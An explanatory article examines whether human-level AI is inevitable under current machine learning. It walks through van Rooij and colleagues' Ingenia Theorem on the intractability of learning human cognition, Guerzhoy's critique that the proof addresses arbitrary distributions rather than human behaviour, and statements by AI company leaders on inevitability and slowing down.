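# Is human-level AI inevitable under current machine learning methods? The arguments against it and their critics

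## The claim of inevitability and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, from holding a conversation to planning a journey or doing research. Definitions differ, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used one based on economically valuable work. The leading AI companies pursue AGI through machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data instead of following rules written by engineers. Some people in the field say this approach is certain to succeed. Others argue that it cannot produce AGI with any realistic amount of resources, or that nobody is in a position to know whether it will.

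In September 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offered a proof that building human-like AI by learning from human data is intractable, meaning roughly that the computing time grows out of all proportion as the situations become more complex. Radboud University in the Netherlands, where Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist, announced to the public that AGI is "far from inevitable". Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied two months later in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, arguing that the proof concerns a different and more general problem. He did agree with van Rooij's group that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

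### Who calls AGI inevitable

Van Rooij and colleagues describe a dominant view in AI that AGI will inevitably arrive soon if the field keeps up its present pace. They add, without giving a reference, that some companies claim to be on the verge of creating it "whether we want to or not". Elsewhere they cite web pages of OpenAI and of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but only to support the weaker claim that the dominant view treats machine learning as the royal road to AGI. The leaders of these companies, speaking in their own names, have also mostly stopped short of calling AGI inevitable.

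The boldest claim of inevitability came sixteen months after the proof, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". His technical reason is that the recipe is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computation. He also argues that if one company holds back, another will build the technology nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stop, authoritarian states will carry on. He therefore calls the idea of stopping "fundamentally untenable". But he wrote "probably", and in a footnote he grants that some uncertainty remains about whether AI will surpass human ability across the board. Someone who is unsure whether something will happen cannot also hold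 that it is strictly bound to happen. His position is better read as high confidence in the technology, combined with the view that nobody can halt it.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that superintelligence, their term for AI far more capable than even AGI, would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop". They reasoned that the benefits are so large, the cost falls every year, more and more groups are building it, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it, they wrote, would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. They did not use the word "inevitable", but the news site The Decoder reported that in their view the emergence of superintelligence "is inevitable". They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability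 grows each year, which implies that they thought people had some control over the process.

In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might take longer than a few thousand days, "but I'm confident we'll get there", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (2024). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*, he also said that deep learning, or machine learning with large neural networks, is an algorithm that can "learn any distribution of data". Taken literally, that goes too far. Guerzhoy points out that theorists have known since the 1980s that no method can feasibly learn some functions from examples, even though those functions are quick to compute. The claim that matters for AGI is narrower, namely that deep learning can learn what people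 do.

Early in 2025 TIME quoted Altman as "confident we know how to build AGI". Later that year he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, so Altman comes about as close to claiming inevitability here as in anything he has published. By the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had quoted both him and Elon Musk as saying that we are already in the singularity, the supposed period in which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow.

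Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind through this period, said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away" (Axios, *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, 2025). A year later he told an audience at Davos that existing systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 he estimated that it was four years away or less (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). These statements are broadly consistent, since AGI could be far beyond today's systems and still only a few years away if progress is fast. He does not claim in any of them that AGI must come. Similarly, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by a research scientist at the same laboratory, plans for AGI without declaring it certain, taking it as the starting point for four pathways to superintelligence.

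OpenAI's tone shifted in September 2026, when Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing its development, possibly together with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). A few days later, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported his public call for pacing. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects systems that increasingly drive their own development "if AI development continues along its current path", and adds that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Slower development could still lead to human-level AI, so this is not a retraction, but both men treat at least the timing as something people decide.

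Van Rooij and colleagues were responding to a view that people do hold, though published statements of it are usually more careful than their summary. The word "inevitable" also covers both the claim that the method will work and the claim that nobody will stop the people using it.

### Possible, feasible and inevitable

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. One of them opens it, so it is *possible* to open the lock without knowing the code. It is also *feasible*, because a thief who tries one combination a second will get through them all in under three hours. With forty dials, opening the lock by guessing is still possible but no longer feasible, because a machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need more than 10²³ years to try them all. This calculation applies only to guessing, not to other methods such as using bolt cutters. Opening even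 the four-dial lock is not *inevitable*, because the thief may never come or the owner may chase him off.

AGI is "possible" if neither logic nor physics rules it out, "feasible" if people can achieve it with realistic resources, and "inevitable" if it is bound to happen. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AGI is possible. They assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that some program can do what people do. But they deny that anyone can find such a program in a realistic amount of time, and they complain that the field has slid from calling AGI possible to calling it feasible and then inevitable.

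They also set a strict standard for the word "inevitable". They argue that building human-like AI amounts to searching for an object in a space of possibilities, and that anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice must prove that a tractable search procedure exists and must already have it. Hardly anyone who calls a technology inevitable means that much, and Amodei, who reasons from competition between companies and states, plainly does not. But what is infeasible cannot be inevitable in either sense, so a sound proof that AGI is infeasible by every available method would defeat Amodei's claim as well as the stricter one. If the proof fails, that removes one objection to inevitability but doesn't otherwise support it.

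The denials differ in the same way, and each needs different evidence. To show that AGI is impossible, one must find something in human thinking that no machine could reproduce by any method, even with unlimited time. No list of present failures could establish such a broad claim. To show that AGI is infeasible *by learning from data*, one must find a lower limit on the resources such learning takes, and the limit must hold for the data people actually produce. Someone could accept this claim and still expect AGI by another route. To show that AGI is not guaranteed, one need only find a gap in the argument for the guarantee or describe a plausible course of events in which AGI never arrives. Radboud's phrase "far from inevitable" belongs with this last and most modest claim. The paper makes the much stronger claim that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to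 resemble a human mind.

### How current systems learn

The systems in dispute are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers in two main stages.

In pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network returns a probability for each word that might come next. The program compares this with the word that did come next and slightly adjusts all the numbers that make up the network, so that the right word would have received a higher probability. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. To predict well across a large share of everything people have written, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people reason. Pachocki describes the result as "grown more than designed".

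In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as a mathematical problem or a programming job, and an automatic checker, another AI model or a person scores each attempt. The training program then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Companies use this stage to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to train it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The finished system can use more computation to produce longer chains of thought, and it can use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. According to Pachocki, current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure.

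Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human output, whereas reinforcement learning rewards results, whether or not a person would have reached them that way. Anyone making an argument about learning from human examples therefore has to show that it also applies to reinforcement learning. Van Rooij and colleagues intend their argument to cover any method, present or future.

### What "intractable" means

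Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, *n*. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Otherwise it is intractable. For example, 2ⁿ doubles whenever *n* grows by one. The table compares how long *n*³ and 2ⁿ steps take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

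| Input size *n* | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps when the number of steps a method takes grows exponentially with the size of its input. A computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large if the method takes *n*³ steps, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, the extra speed adds only about ten to the input size. The line between tractable and intractable is still rough. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but is useless in practice, and some growth rates between polynomial and exponential also count as intractable.

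Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, a school might want an exam timetable in which no pupil has two exams at once. Anyone can check a proposed timetable quickly, but no known method finds one in polynomial time for every possible school. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. The P versus NP question, whether the two classes are the same, remains open, though most specialists expect that they differ.

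A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. Some NP-hard problems are intractable whether or not P equals NP, but concluding that a problem is intractable from its NP-hardness alone requires assuming that P and NP differ. Van Rooij and colleagues, like many authors, use "intractable" and "NP-hard" almost interchangeably. Their conclusion rests on a form of this assumption that also covers methods using random choices, and few of their critics would dispute that assumption.

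NP-hardness describes the worst case of a whole problem, meaning the hardest inputs of each size, so an NP-hard timetabling problem may still be easy to solve for most real schools. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes the same point about mathematics, where the argument that finding proofs is inherently hard concerns a problem with infinitely many instances and leaves open how hard any particular theorem is to prove.

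To show that a new problem is hard, theorists use a reduction, a method that solves one problem with the help of a solver for another. School algebra has a small example. Suppose a machine can only square numbers, add, subtract and divide by four. It can still multiply, because

*a* × *b* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²) / 4.

One can multiply 7 by 5 by squaring their sum, 12, and their difference, 2, then subtracting 4 from 144 and dividing the resulting 140 by 4 to get 35. Squaring therefore cannot be much easier than multiplying, because a fast way to square would also give a fast way to multiply. It is easy to get the direction of this kind of argument backwards. To show that a new problem is hard, one shows that a solver for it could be used to solve a problem already known to be hard. If the solver were fast, the known problem would be easy, so no fast solver exists.

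The solver must also accept every input the method produces. If the squaring machine took only numbers up to ten, calculating 7 × 5 would fail at the first step, which requires the square of 12. Van Rooij and colleagues obtained their result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, by a reduction, and much of the dispute with Guerzhoy is about which inputs their imagined solver must accept.

### The main positions

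Van Rooij and colleagues hold that human-level AI is possible in principle but that learning it from data is infeasible. Guerzhoy holds that they have not shown it to be infeasible, though he does not claim to have shown that it is feasible. Other writers offer different formal arguments, some of which, if correct, would rule out human-level AI on any computer, however it was built or trained. A larger group of sceptics relies on how current systems work and where they fail, rather than on a formal proof. One of them, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Davos meeting that large language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach, Fortune reported. Researchers on the other side think that current methods are enough, or nearly so, given more computation. Some who share that confidence,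 including Pachocki, still regard what happens next as a matter of choice.

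## The case that learning human cognition from data is intractable

People can apply anything they know to any situation they meet. Van Rooij and colleagues describe someone who plays chess, works out why her opponent has stormed off, and later uses the scene in a novel. A chess program doesn't need this ability, because it deals only with a fixed board, a few kinds of pieces and a short list of rules. Cognitive scientists call the ability domain generality, and many have long regarded it as the reason human thinking is so hard to explain or reproduce. The proof restates this difficulty as the mathematical question of how fast the work of learning human behaviour grows as situations become more complex.

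### Dr. Ingenia and her advantages

The proof begins with a thought experiment about an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. She can sample from a situation-behaviour distribution, *D*, which gives the probability that a situation arises and that a person responds to it in a particular way. Each sample pairs one situation with one thing a person might do in it. The situation could be a traveller's question at a ticket counter, along with any other relevant context, and the behaviour could be the clerk's reply. She must use these samples to find an algorithm that responds to situations roughly as people do.

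Van Rooij and colleagues give her five advantages:

- She can sample at random and without bias.
- Her data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant details.
- She can use any method at all, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- She needs to succeed only slightly more often than luck would allow, and her AI needs to match human behaviour only slightly better than chance.
- She knows that an algorithm meeting this low standard exists.

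The last advantage follows from the assumption that human thinking is a form of computation. Besides the algorithm that produces people's behaviour, many others may produce human-like behaviour.

Real engineers are much worse off. They train their systems largely on text from the internet, and they seldom know who produced a given item or exactly what situation prompted it. It is also often unclear where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins. Van Rooij and colleagues leave these problems out because they want a lower bound on the work the task requires. They reason that if Dr. Ingenia cannot do it with perfect data and every conceivable method, then engineers with poor data and today's methods cannot do it either.

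### AI-by-Learning

The formal version of Dr. Ingenia's problem is called AI-by-Learning. It represents each situation *s* as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how much detail a situation contains. Each behaviour *b* is also a string of zeros and ones, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The behaviours that people might display in situation *s* form a smaller set, *B*ₛ.

Dr. Ingenia must write her algorithm, *A*, as a program that fits within a size limit, *K*. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest thinking of *K* as the computer memory she has available. If she buys more memory, she faces the same problem with a larger *K*, because even the largest neural network has a finite size.

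She also chooses the kind of program to search among, which could be neural networks or anything else. The only restriction is that it must be able to express at least simple neural networks in which information flows in one direction, or something equally powerful, since anything less would be too simple to capture human thinking. She may also assume that every candidate program runs quickly. The theorem therefore concerns the difficulty of *finding* the right program, and it would hold even if human thinking itself takes very little computation.

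With these pieces in place, the problem is as follows.

*Given:* a size limit *K* and the means to draw samples from *D*.

*Task:* find a program of size *K* or less for an algorithm *A* which, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *s* is a situation drawn at random from *D*.

The left-hand side is the probability that the algorithm responds to a random situation with an acceptable behaviour. On the right, |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the share of behaviours that are acceptable, which is also the chance that a random guess succeeds. The algorithm has to beat random guessing by a margin of ε(*n*), and Dr. Ingenia has to find such an algorithm with probability δ(*n*).

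Suppose each behaviour is a string of ten binary digits, which gives 1,024 possible behaviours, and four are acceptable in each situation. Random guessing then succeeds 0.39% of the time. If the margin is one percentage point, Dr. Ingenia's algorithm passes if it responds acceptably in 1.4% of situations. It doesn't have to match how often people choose each of the four acceptable behaviours, and could give the same one whenever a given situation arises.

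Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed power *d* they are at least 1/*n*ᵈ once *n* is large enough. For situations of 100 digits, 1/*n*² is one in 10,000, so Dr. Ingenia could fail 9,999 times out of 10,000 and still count as successful. A success rate of 1/2ⁿ, which for 100 digits is less than one in 10³⁰, would be negligible.

The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. More precisely, van Rooij and colleagues state in the appendix to their paper that if some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, then NP lies within BPP. BPP is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time if allowed random choices and a small chance of error. The theorem therefore depends on the unproved assumption that NP does not lie within BPP.

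### The hard problem behind the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues start their reduction from a hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as somewhat unnatural and as having no special connection to human cognition.

Imagine a large supply of cards. The front of each card shows a row of *n* black and white squares, and the back shows either a cross or a circle. Someone promises that one of two things is true:

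1. Some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts the back of the card from the front every time.
2. No program of size *k* or less, however long it runs, predicts the back correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)).

The problem is to decide which case is true from a sample of the cards. The constant δ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the δ(*n*) in AI-by-Learning. If δ is one half and there are 100 squares, the bound in the second case is about 50.1%. With 10,000 squares, it exceeds 50% by less than one part in 10³⁰. The choice is therefore between perfect prediction and what is practically coin-flipping.

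The obvious way to tell such different cases apart is to try every program of size *k* or less, but the number of these doubles with each extra binary digit of program length. A sample of cards doesn't reveal which program to try, and even after a million programs have failed, a perfect one may still be among the rest.

The problem's hardness comes from a theorem in Shuichi Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which shows that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. The theorem settled a question about the difficulty of learning efficient programs that the computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised about three decades earlier. Ko had also shown that the methods used in the great majority of complexity theory proofs could not answer it.

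Hirahara's result is stronger than the proof needs. In the first case, the perfect program can be a very simple one that checks whether an odd or even number of certain squares on the card are black. In the second case, even programs somewhat larger than the size limit do no better than chance. The problem is NP-hard even with this extra gap between the cases, so the version van Rooij's group uses, with the same size limit in both cases, is also NP-hard.

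The difficulty depends on the size limit. As Hirahara points out, Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the school method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds *some* odd-or-even rule that fits the cards. Deciding whether a small program can express such a rule is hard. Writing out any odd-or-even rule in full takes only about *n* binary digits, one for each square to record whether the rule uses it, so the hard cases must be ones where the size limit is too tight for this. With a program a little longer than *n* digits, a learner could find a rule by Gaussian elimination and write it down.

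This fits awkwardly with the picture of *K* as memory that Dr. Ingenia can buy. In the card problems in Hirahara's theorem, she could make her task easy by buying enough memory to write out the rule, and real neural networks are usually far larger than the description of any one situation they deal with. The theorem still holds, because a method that solves AI-by-Learning must work for every value of *K*, including the tight values that make these problems hard.

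One can defend the broader conclusion without a tight size limit. Results from the 1980s show that, under assumptions behind modern cryptography, no method can feasibly learn certain functions, even if the learner may answer with any efficient program. Those assumptions are stronger than the one behind the Ingenia Theorem. When Hirahara wrote, nobody had shown that learning without the tight size limit is NP-hard, and he described fundamental obstacles to doing so.

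### How the proof works

The proof assumes that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists and shows that it would also provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. To apply the method to the cards, one treats the front of each card as a situation and the back as the behaviour, and sets the size limit *K* equal to *k*. The two possible behaviours are a cross and a circle, so random guessing is right half the time. The cards need not resemble anything people do. Guerzhoy objects to this step because it requires the supposed method to learn from an arbitrary distribution rather than a human one.

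The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the learning method many times, giving it a new sample of cards each time. Each run produces a program.
2. Test each program on further cards that the learning method has not seen, and count its correct predictions.
3. Keep the program with the highest score.
4. If its score is clearly above 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

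Suppose that, whenever a perfect program exists, each run has a 1% chance of producing a program that is right 60% of the time. The chance that 500 runs all fail is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.993.

The next task is to recognise the successful program. Suppose each program predicts 4,000 new cards. A program that does no better than chance will get about 2,000 right, with a standard deviation (the typical variation due to luck) of about 32. A program that is right 60% of the time will get about 2,400, with a standard deviation of about 31. A threshold of 55%, or 2,200 correct predictions, is more than six standard deviations from both averages. Even with 500 programs that do no better than chance, the probability that any of them reaches the threshold is less than one in a million.

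If a perfect program exists, then beating chance is possible, and by assumption the learning method can do it. One of the 500 programs will then almost certainly score about 2,400, and the procedure correctly answers yes. If no program of size *k* beats chance by a meaningful amount, the learning method can't produce one that does. All 500 programs then score about 2,000, and the procedure correctly answers no.

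The procedure only has to find a program that is right, say, 60% of the time, because in the second case no such program exists. The theorem therefore applies even to a method that only occasionally produces a poor imitation, since that method would solve a problem that specialists believe to be intractable.

Repeatedly running and testing the method must also take only polynomial time. The figures above are for *n* = 10, if a run succeeds with probability 1/*n*² and the resulting program beats chance by 1/*n*. In general, reaching a similar level of certainty takes about 5*n*² runs with 36*n*² test cards each, or 180*n*⁴ test predictions in total. This number is large, but it grows only as a fixed power of *n*. If each run succeeded with probability 1/2ⁿ, the procedure would need about 5 × 2ⁿ runs and would no longer take polynomial time. The requirement that δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) be non-negligible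 rules this out.

A polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning would therefore yield one for Perfect-vs-Chance and, by Hirahara's theorem, for every problem in NP. If specialists are right that some problems in NP have no such method, AI-by-Learning has none either.

### Which methods the proof covers

Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including reinforcement learning, and the proof extends to some forms of it. Suppose a system gets a reward whenever it responds to a random situation as a person would. In the card version, the testing procedure can supply this reward by showing the front of a card, waiting for a prediction and comparing it with the back. The reward gives the system only information it could have obtained from ordinary samples.

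Adding an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether computer code works, does not affect the proof, because the checker is just another computation and so counts as part of the learning method. But if the system could choose its own situations and ask what people would do in them, the proof would not apply without a further argument. Perfect-vs-Chance provides only random cards, and the system has no way to find out what would be on the back of a card it made up.

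### From the theorem to decoys

The theorem allows for success in very simple situations. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data for situations as complex as those people face in real life. This goes somewhat further than the theorem, which only rules out polynomial time. For example, a method that takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps counts as intractable, but for *n* = 100 it would finish in about five and a half hours on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. For *n* = 1,000 it would need about 25 trillion years, so the time does eventually become astronomical. The theorem does not establish how soon this happens, which depends on the method.

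Van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to the systems companies build. Engineers have to finish in a realistic amount of time, so they either use a tractable procedure or stop an intractable one early. No tractable procedure solves AI-by-Learning, and a procedure that stops early hasn't solved it. They conclude that these systems necessarily fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. They call such systems "decoys" because they look human-like without approximating human cognition.

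Taken literally, this claim means that, across situations of real-life complexity, today's chatbots respond acceptably hardly more often than a program that picks its responses at random. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict people's experience with these systems. They explain the discrepancy by saying that the field tests its systems too leniently. Researchers choose a particular dataset and scoring method, then treat an improvement on the previous best score as if it showed good performance in general. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that more rigorous tests would quickly show that the systems behave differently from people. They predict a cycle in which someone announces that an AI has a human-like ability and someone else shows that it doesn't. The examples they cite date from 2024 or earlier, so those examples cannot show how the systems of 2026 would do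 in such tests.

They also write that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". By itself, this is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any system with a fixed error rate, however low, makes exponentially more errors as situations get longer to describe. There are more than 10³⁰ possible situations of 100 binary digits, so if all were equally likely, a system that responded correctly to 99.9% of them would still be wrong in more than 10²⁷. The claim that current systems are decoys depends on their failing to beat chance by a meaningful margin, not on how many errors they make.

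### Why building a mind in parts would not help

Van Rooij and colleagues give two reasons why engineers would not avoid the problem by building separate systems for language, planning and perception and joining them later, instead of trying to reproduce all of human thinking at once.

Van Rooij's group argues that modelling language, reasoning or perception alone runs into the same difficulty as modelling human cognition as a whole, unlike modelling a narrower skill such as playing chess. People can use these broader abilities in an unlimited range of situations. Understanding a conversation, for example, may require knowledge of anything from cookery to criminal law. The argument relies on a judgement about what these abilities involve, since language and perception do not appear in the proof itself.

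The other concerns putting the parts together. Suppose engineers could build every part and combine them all in polynomial time. If there were ten parts, each taking *n*³ steps, and combining them took *n*⁴, the whole job would take 10*n*³ + *n*⁴ steps, which is still polynomial. The engineers would then have a tractable way to reproduce all of human cognition, which the Ingenia Theorem rules out. So at least one of the two stages must be intractable. Engineers might be able to build all the parts but have no feasible way to make them work together like a human mind.

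This second argument is valid if the theorem applies to human cognition as a whole, and it covers any plan for dividing up the work. But it adds no independent evidence, because someone who doubts that the theorem applies to the whole has no reason to accept the conclusion about the parts.

### What the argument means for cognitive science

Van Rooij and colleagues want to protect the study of the human mind at least as much as they want to correct predictions about AI. Some psychologists have proposed replacing human participants in experiments with AI systems, and others treat the systems as models of how people think. If the systems are decoys, such research studies the wrong thing. Van Rooij's group likens this to confusing a map with the territory, and adds that the map is a poor one.

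They trace the mistake to a view they call "makeism". Makeists believe that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it would be enough to explain it. Some also believe that nobody can explain cognition without building it. The idea is much older than today's neural networks. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines could already think and learn, and that the range of problems they could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

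Van Rooij and colleagues reject makeism, but they still want cognitive scientists to use the idea that thinking is computation to test their theories. For instance, if a theory of how people make decisions requires an intractable computation, the theory is probably wrong or incomplete, because people do make decisions in a reasonable time. A researcher can check for this problem with mathematics alone, without building an artificial mind.

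### The 2026 restatement

In June 2026, two of the six researchers behind the proof returned to it in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, treating them as theories of the mind, and trying to automate cognitive science. The first warning rests directly on the Ingenia Theorem. Van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and that any system built in the short term is a decoy. The remark about the sun illustrates intractability, since the theorem gives no date.

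The article connects the theorem to a separate problem, though it adds no new proof. According to van Rooij and Guest, existing computational models of human abilities are either tractable but limited to a certain range of inputs, or domain-general but intractable. This problem concerns how much computation a model needs to run, whereas the Ingenia Theorem concerns how much computation it takes to find a model by learning. Together, the two would mean that nobody has a workable general model of abilities such as reasoning or planning, and that machine learning offers no realistic way to get one.

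An earlier version, the preprint by van Rooij and Guest, made some of the same points in more absolute terms.

| Subject | Preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI systems can approximate people | They "cannot possibly" do so "in any reliable way" | They "cannot realistically" do so "in any reliable domain-general way" |
| Whether machine learning will yield tractable accounts of general human abilities | It will not | There is "no good reason to believe" that it will |
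| Someone who presents an AI system as a theory of cognition | Is overstating what the system can do | Is "more likely than not" overstating it |

The published wording fits the theorem better. A proof of intractability concerns what people can achieve with realistic resources, and the original paper accepts that human-like AI is possible in principle, so the proof could support no claim stronger than "cannot realistically". The added word "domain-general" also allows for AI systems that reliably imitate people on particular tasks, which the preprint had allowed for only in a footnote.

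The two researchers were less cautious when speaking to the public. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the article, van Rooij says that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition and that companies "won't even be able to get close", however many resources they use. Guest says that AI "can never meaningfully replicate human cognition". Her statement isn't limited to machine learning or to realistic resources, so it goes beyond what the Ingenia Theorem could establish, even if the theorem applies to human behaviour as its authors intend.

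## The objection that the proof is about a different problem

Guerzhoy accepts that a fast method for learning from every distribution would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and therefore that no such method exists if the usual assumptions hold. He objects that engineers who want human-like AI only have to learn from a single distribution, the one people produce. He posted this reply as a preprint in November 2024, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof, published it in 2026. His revised preprint keeps the same central objection, with several more examples and new sections on worst-case analysis and on whether the theorem sets a lower bound.

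### The two meanings of *D*

When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, *D* stands for the behaviour people may show in different situations, such as a clerk's reply to a traveller. In the proof, they feed the cards from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance to the learning method and call the distribution of those cards *D* as well. *D* can then be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including one that has nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy quotes the appendix to the proof, where the supposed method has to learn "regardless of the distribution".

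A method could work on human behaviour and fail on the cards. The reduction would then fail too, just as a machine that squares only numbers up to ten can't be used to multiply 7 by 5 when the calculation needs the square of their sum, 12.

| | No fast method learns every *D* | No fast method learns the human *D* |
|---|---|---|
| What would prove it | For each method, some distribution on which it fails | The failure of every method on human behaviour |
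| What would refute it | One method that succeeds on all distributions | One method that succeeds on human behaviour |
| Status | Follows from the theorem, if NP does not lie within BPP | Unproved |

The theorem implies that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it can be a different distribution for each method. Similarly, no medicine cures every disease, but it doesn't follow that no medicine cures malaria. Van Rooij's group has not shown that any fast learning method fails on the human distribution.

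Guerzhoy argues that if *D* can be anything, "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem, which is just learning a function from examples. Theorists already knew that this general problem has no feasible solution.

The proof's one restriction on *D* is that a program must be able to generate samples from it in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij herself both imply that this restriction is significant, but he argues that it excludes far too little. A fast program can easily generate strings of symbols that break every rule of grammar, so the restriction allows a distribution full of such strings, although people hardly ever produce them.

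Restricting the distributions in this way can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Under the standard definition of learnability, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner must succeed on every distribution, including those that no fast program could sample from. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a learning problem that needs exponentially many examples under this definition, but only polynomially many if the learner faces only distributions that a fast program can sample from. This result doesn't weaken the Ingenia Theorem, which already includes the restriction.

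Human behaviour rules out many more distributions. One of Guerzhoy's examples is chess, where any distribution of human moves has to reflect the rules. Only 20 of the 4,032 possible pairs of different starting and finishing squares are legal first moves for White, so a program given the rules can discard more than 99% of the pairs before it has seen anyone play.

### Image labels in place of human behaviour

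Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. If each situation is a photograph and each behaviour is its label, every step of the proof still holds, because the proof relies only on the fact that a fast program can sample from *D*. The proof would then imply that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to label them in 2012.

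Guerzhoy infers that at least one of the following is true:

1. The formal definitions do not capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable.
2. The proof is flawed.
3. Engineers solved ImageNet even though it is intractable.

He grants that the last is a remote theoretical possibility, so in the revised preprint he adds a task that is certainly tractable. The learner has to tell images whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. It could do this by calculating the average brightness of each sample image, trying each whole number on the scale as a cut-off, and keeping the one that fits best. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

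The brightness task also answers an objection that defenders of the theorem could raise about ImageNet. Intractability concerns how quickly the work grows as inputs get larger, and success on one collection of photographs of limited size is weak evidence about that growth. But the brightness task can use images of any size, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

Defenders could also say that labelling a fixed set of photographs is a narrow skill, whereas human perception works across many domains. Guerzhoy agrees that image recognition in general is not a solved problem. However, nothing in the proof distinguishes narrow tasks from general ones. Van Rooij and colleagues explain in words why human cognition should be harder to reproduce than chess, and they may be right, but the reduction doesn't use that explanation.

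### Whether the theorem sets a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues regard the theorem as a lower bound on the work real engineers face, because Dr. Ingenia has many advantages over them.

Guerzhoy replies that they made Dr. Ingenia's problem easier in some ways without showing that they hadn't made it harder in others. She has perfect data and needs to beat chance only slightly, but her method must cope with every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Similarly, a translator might have a week for each page and be allowed to submit rough drafts, but have to be ready to translate from any possible language. If she couldn't do the job, we couldn't conclude anything about how hard it is to translate from French.

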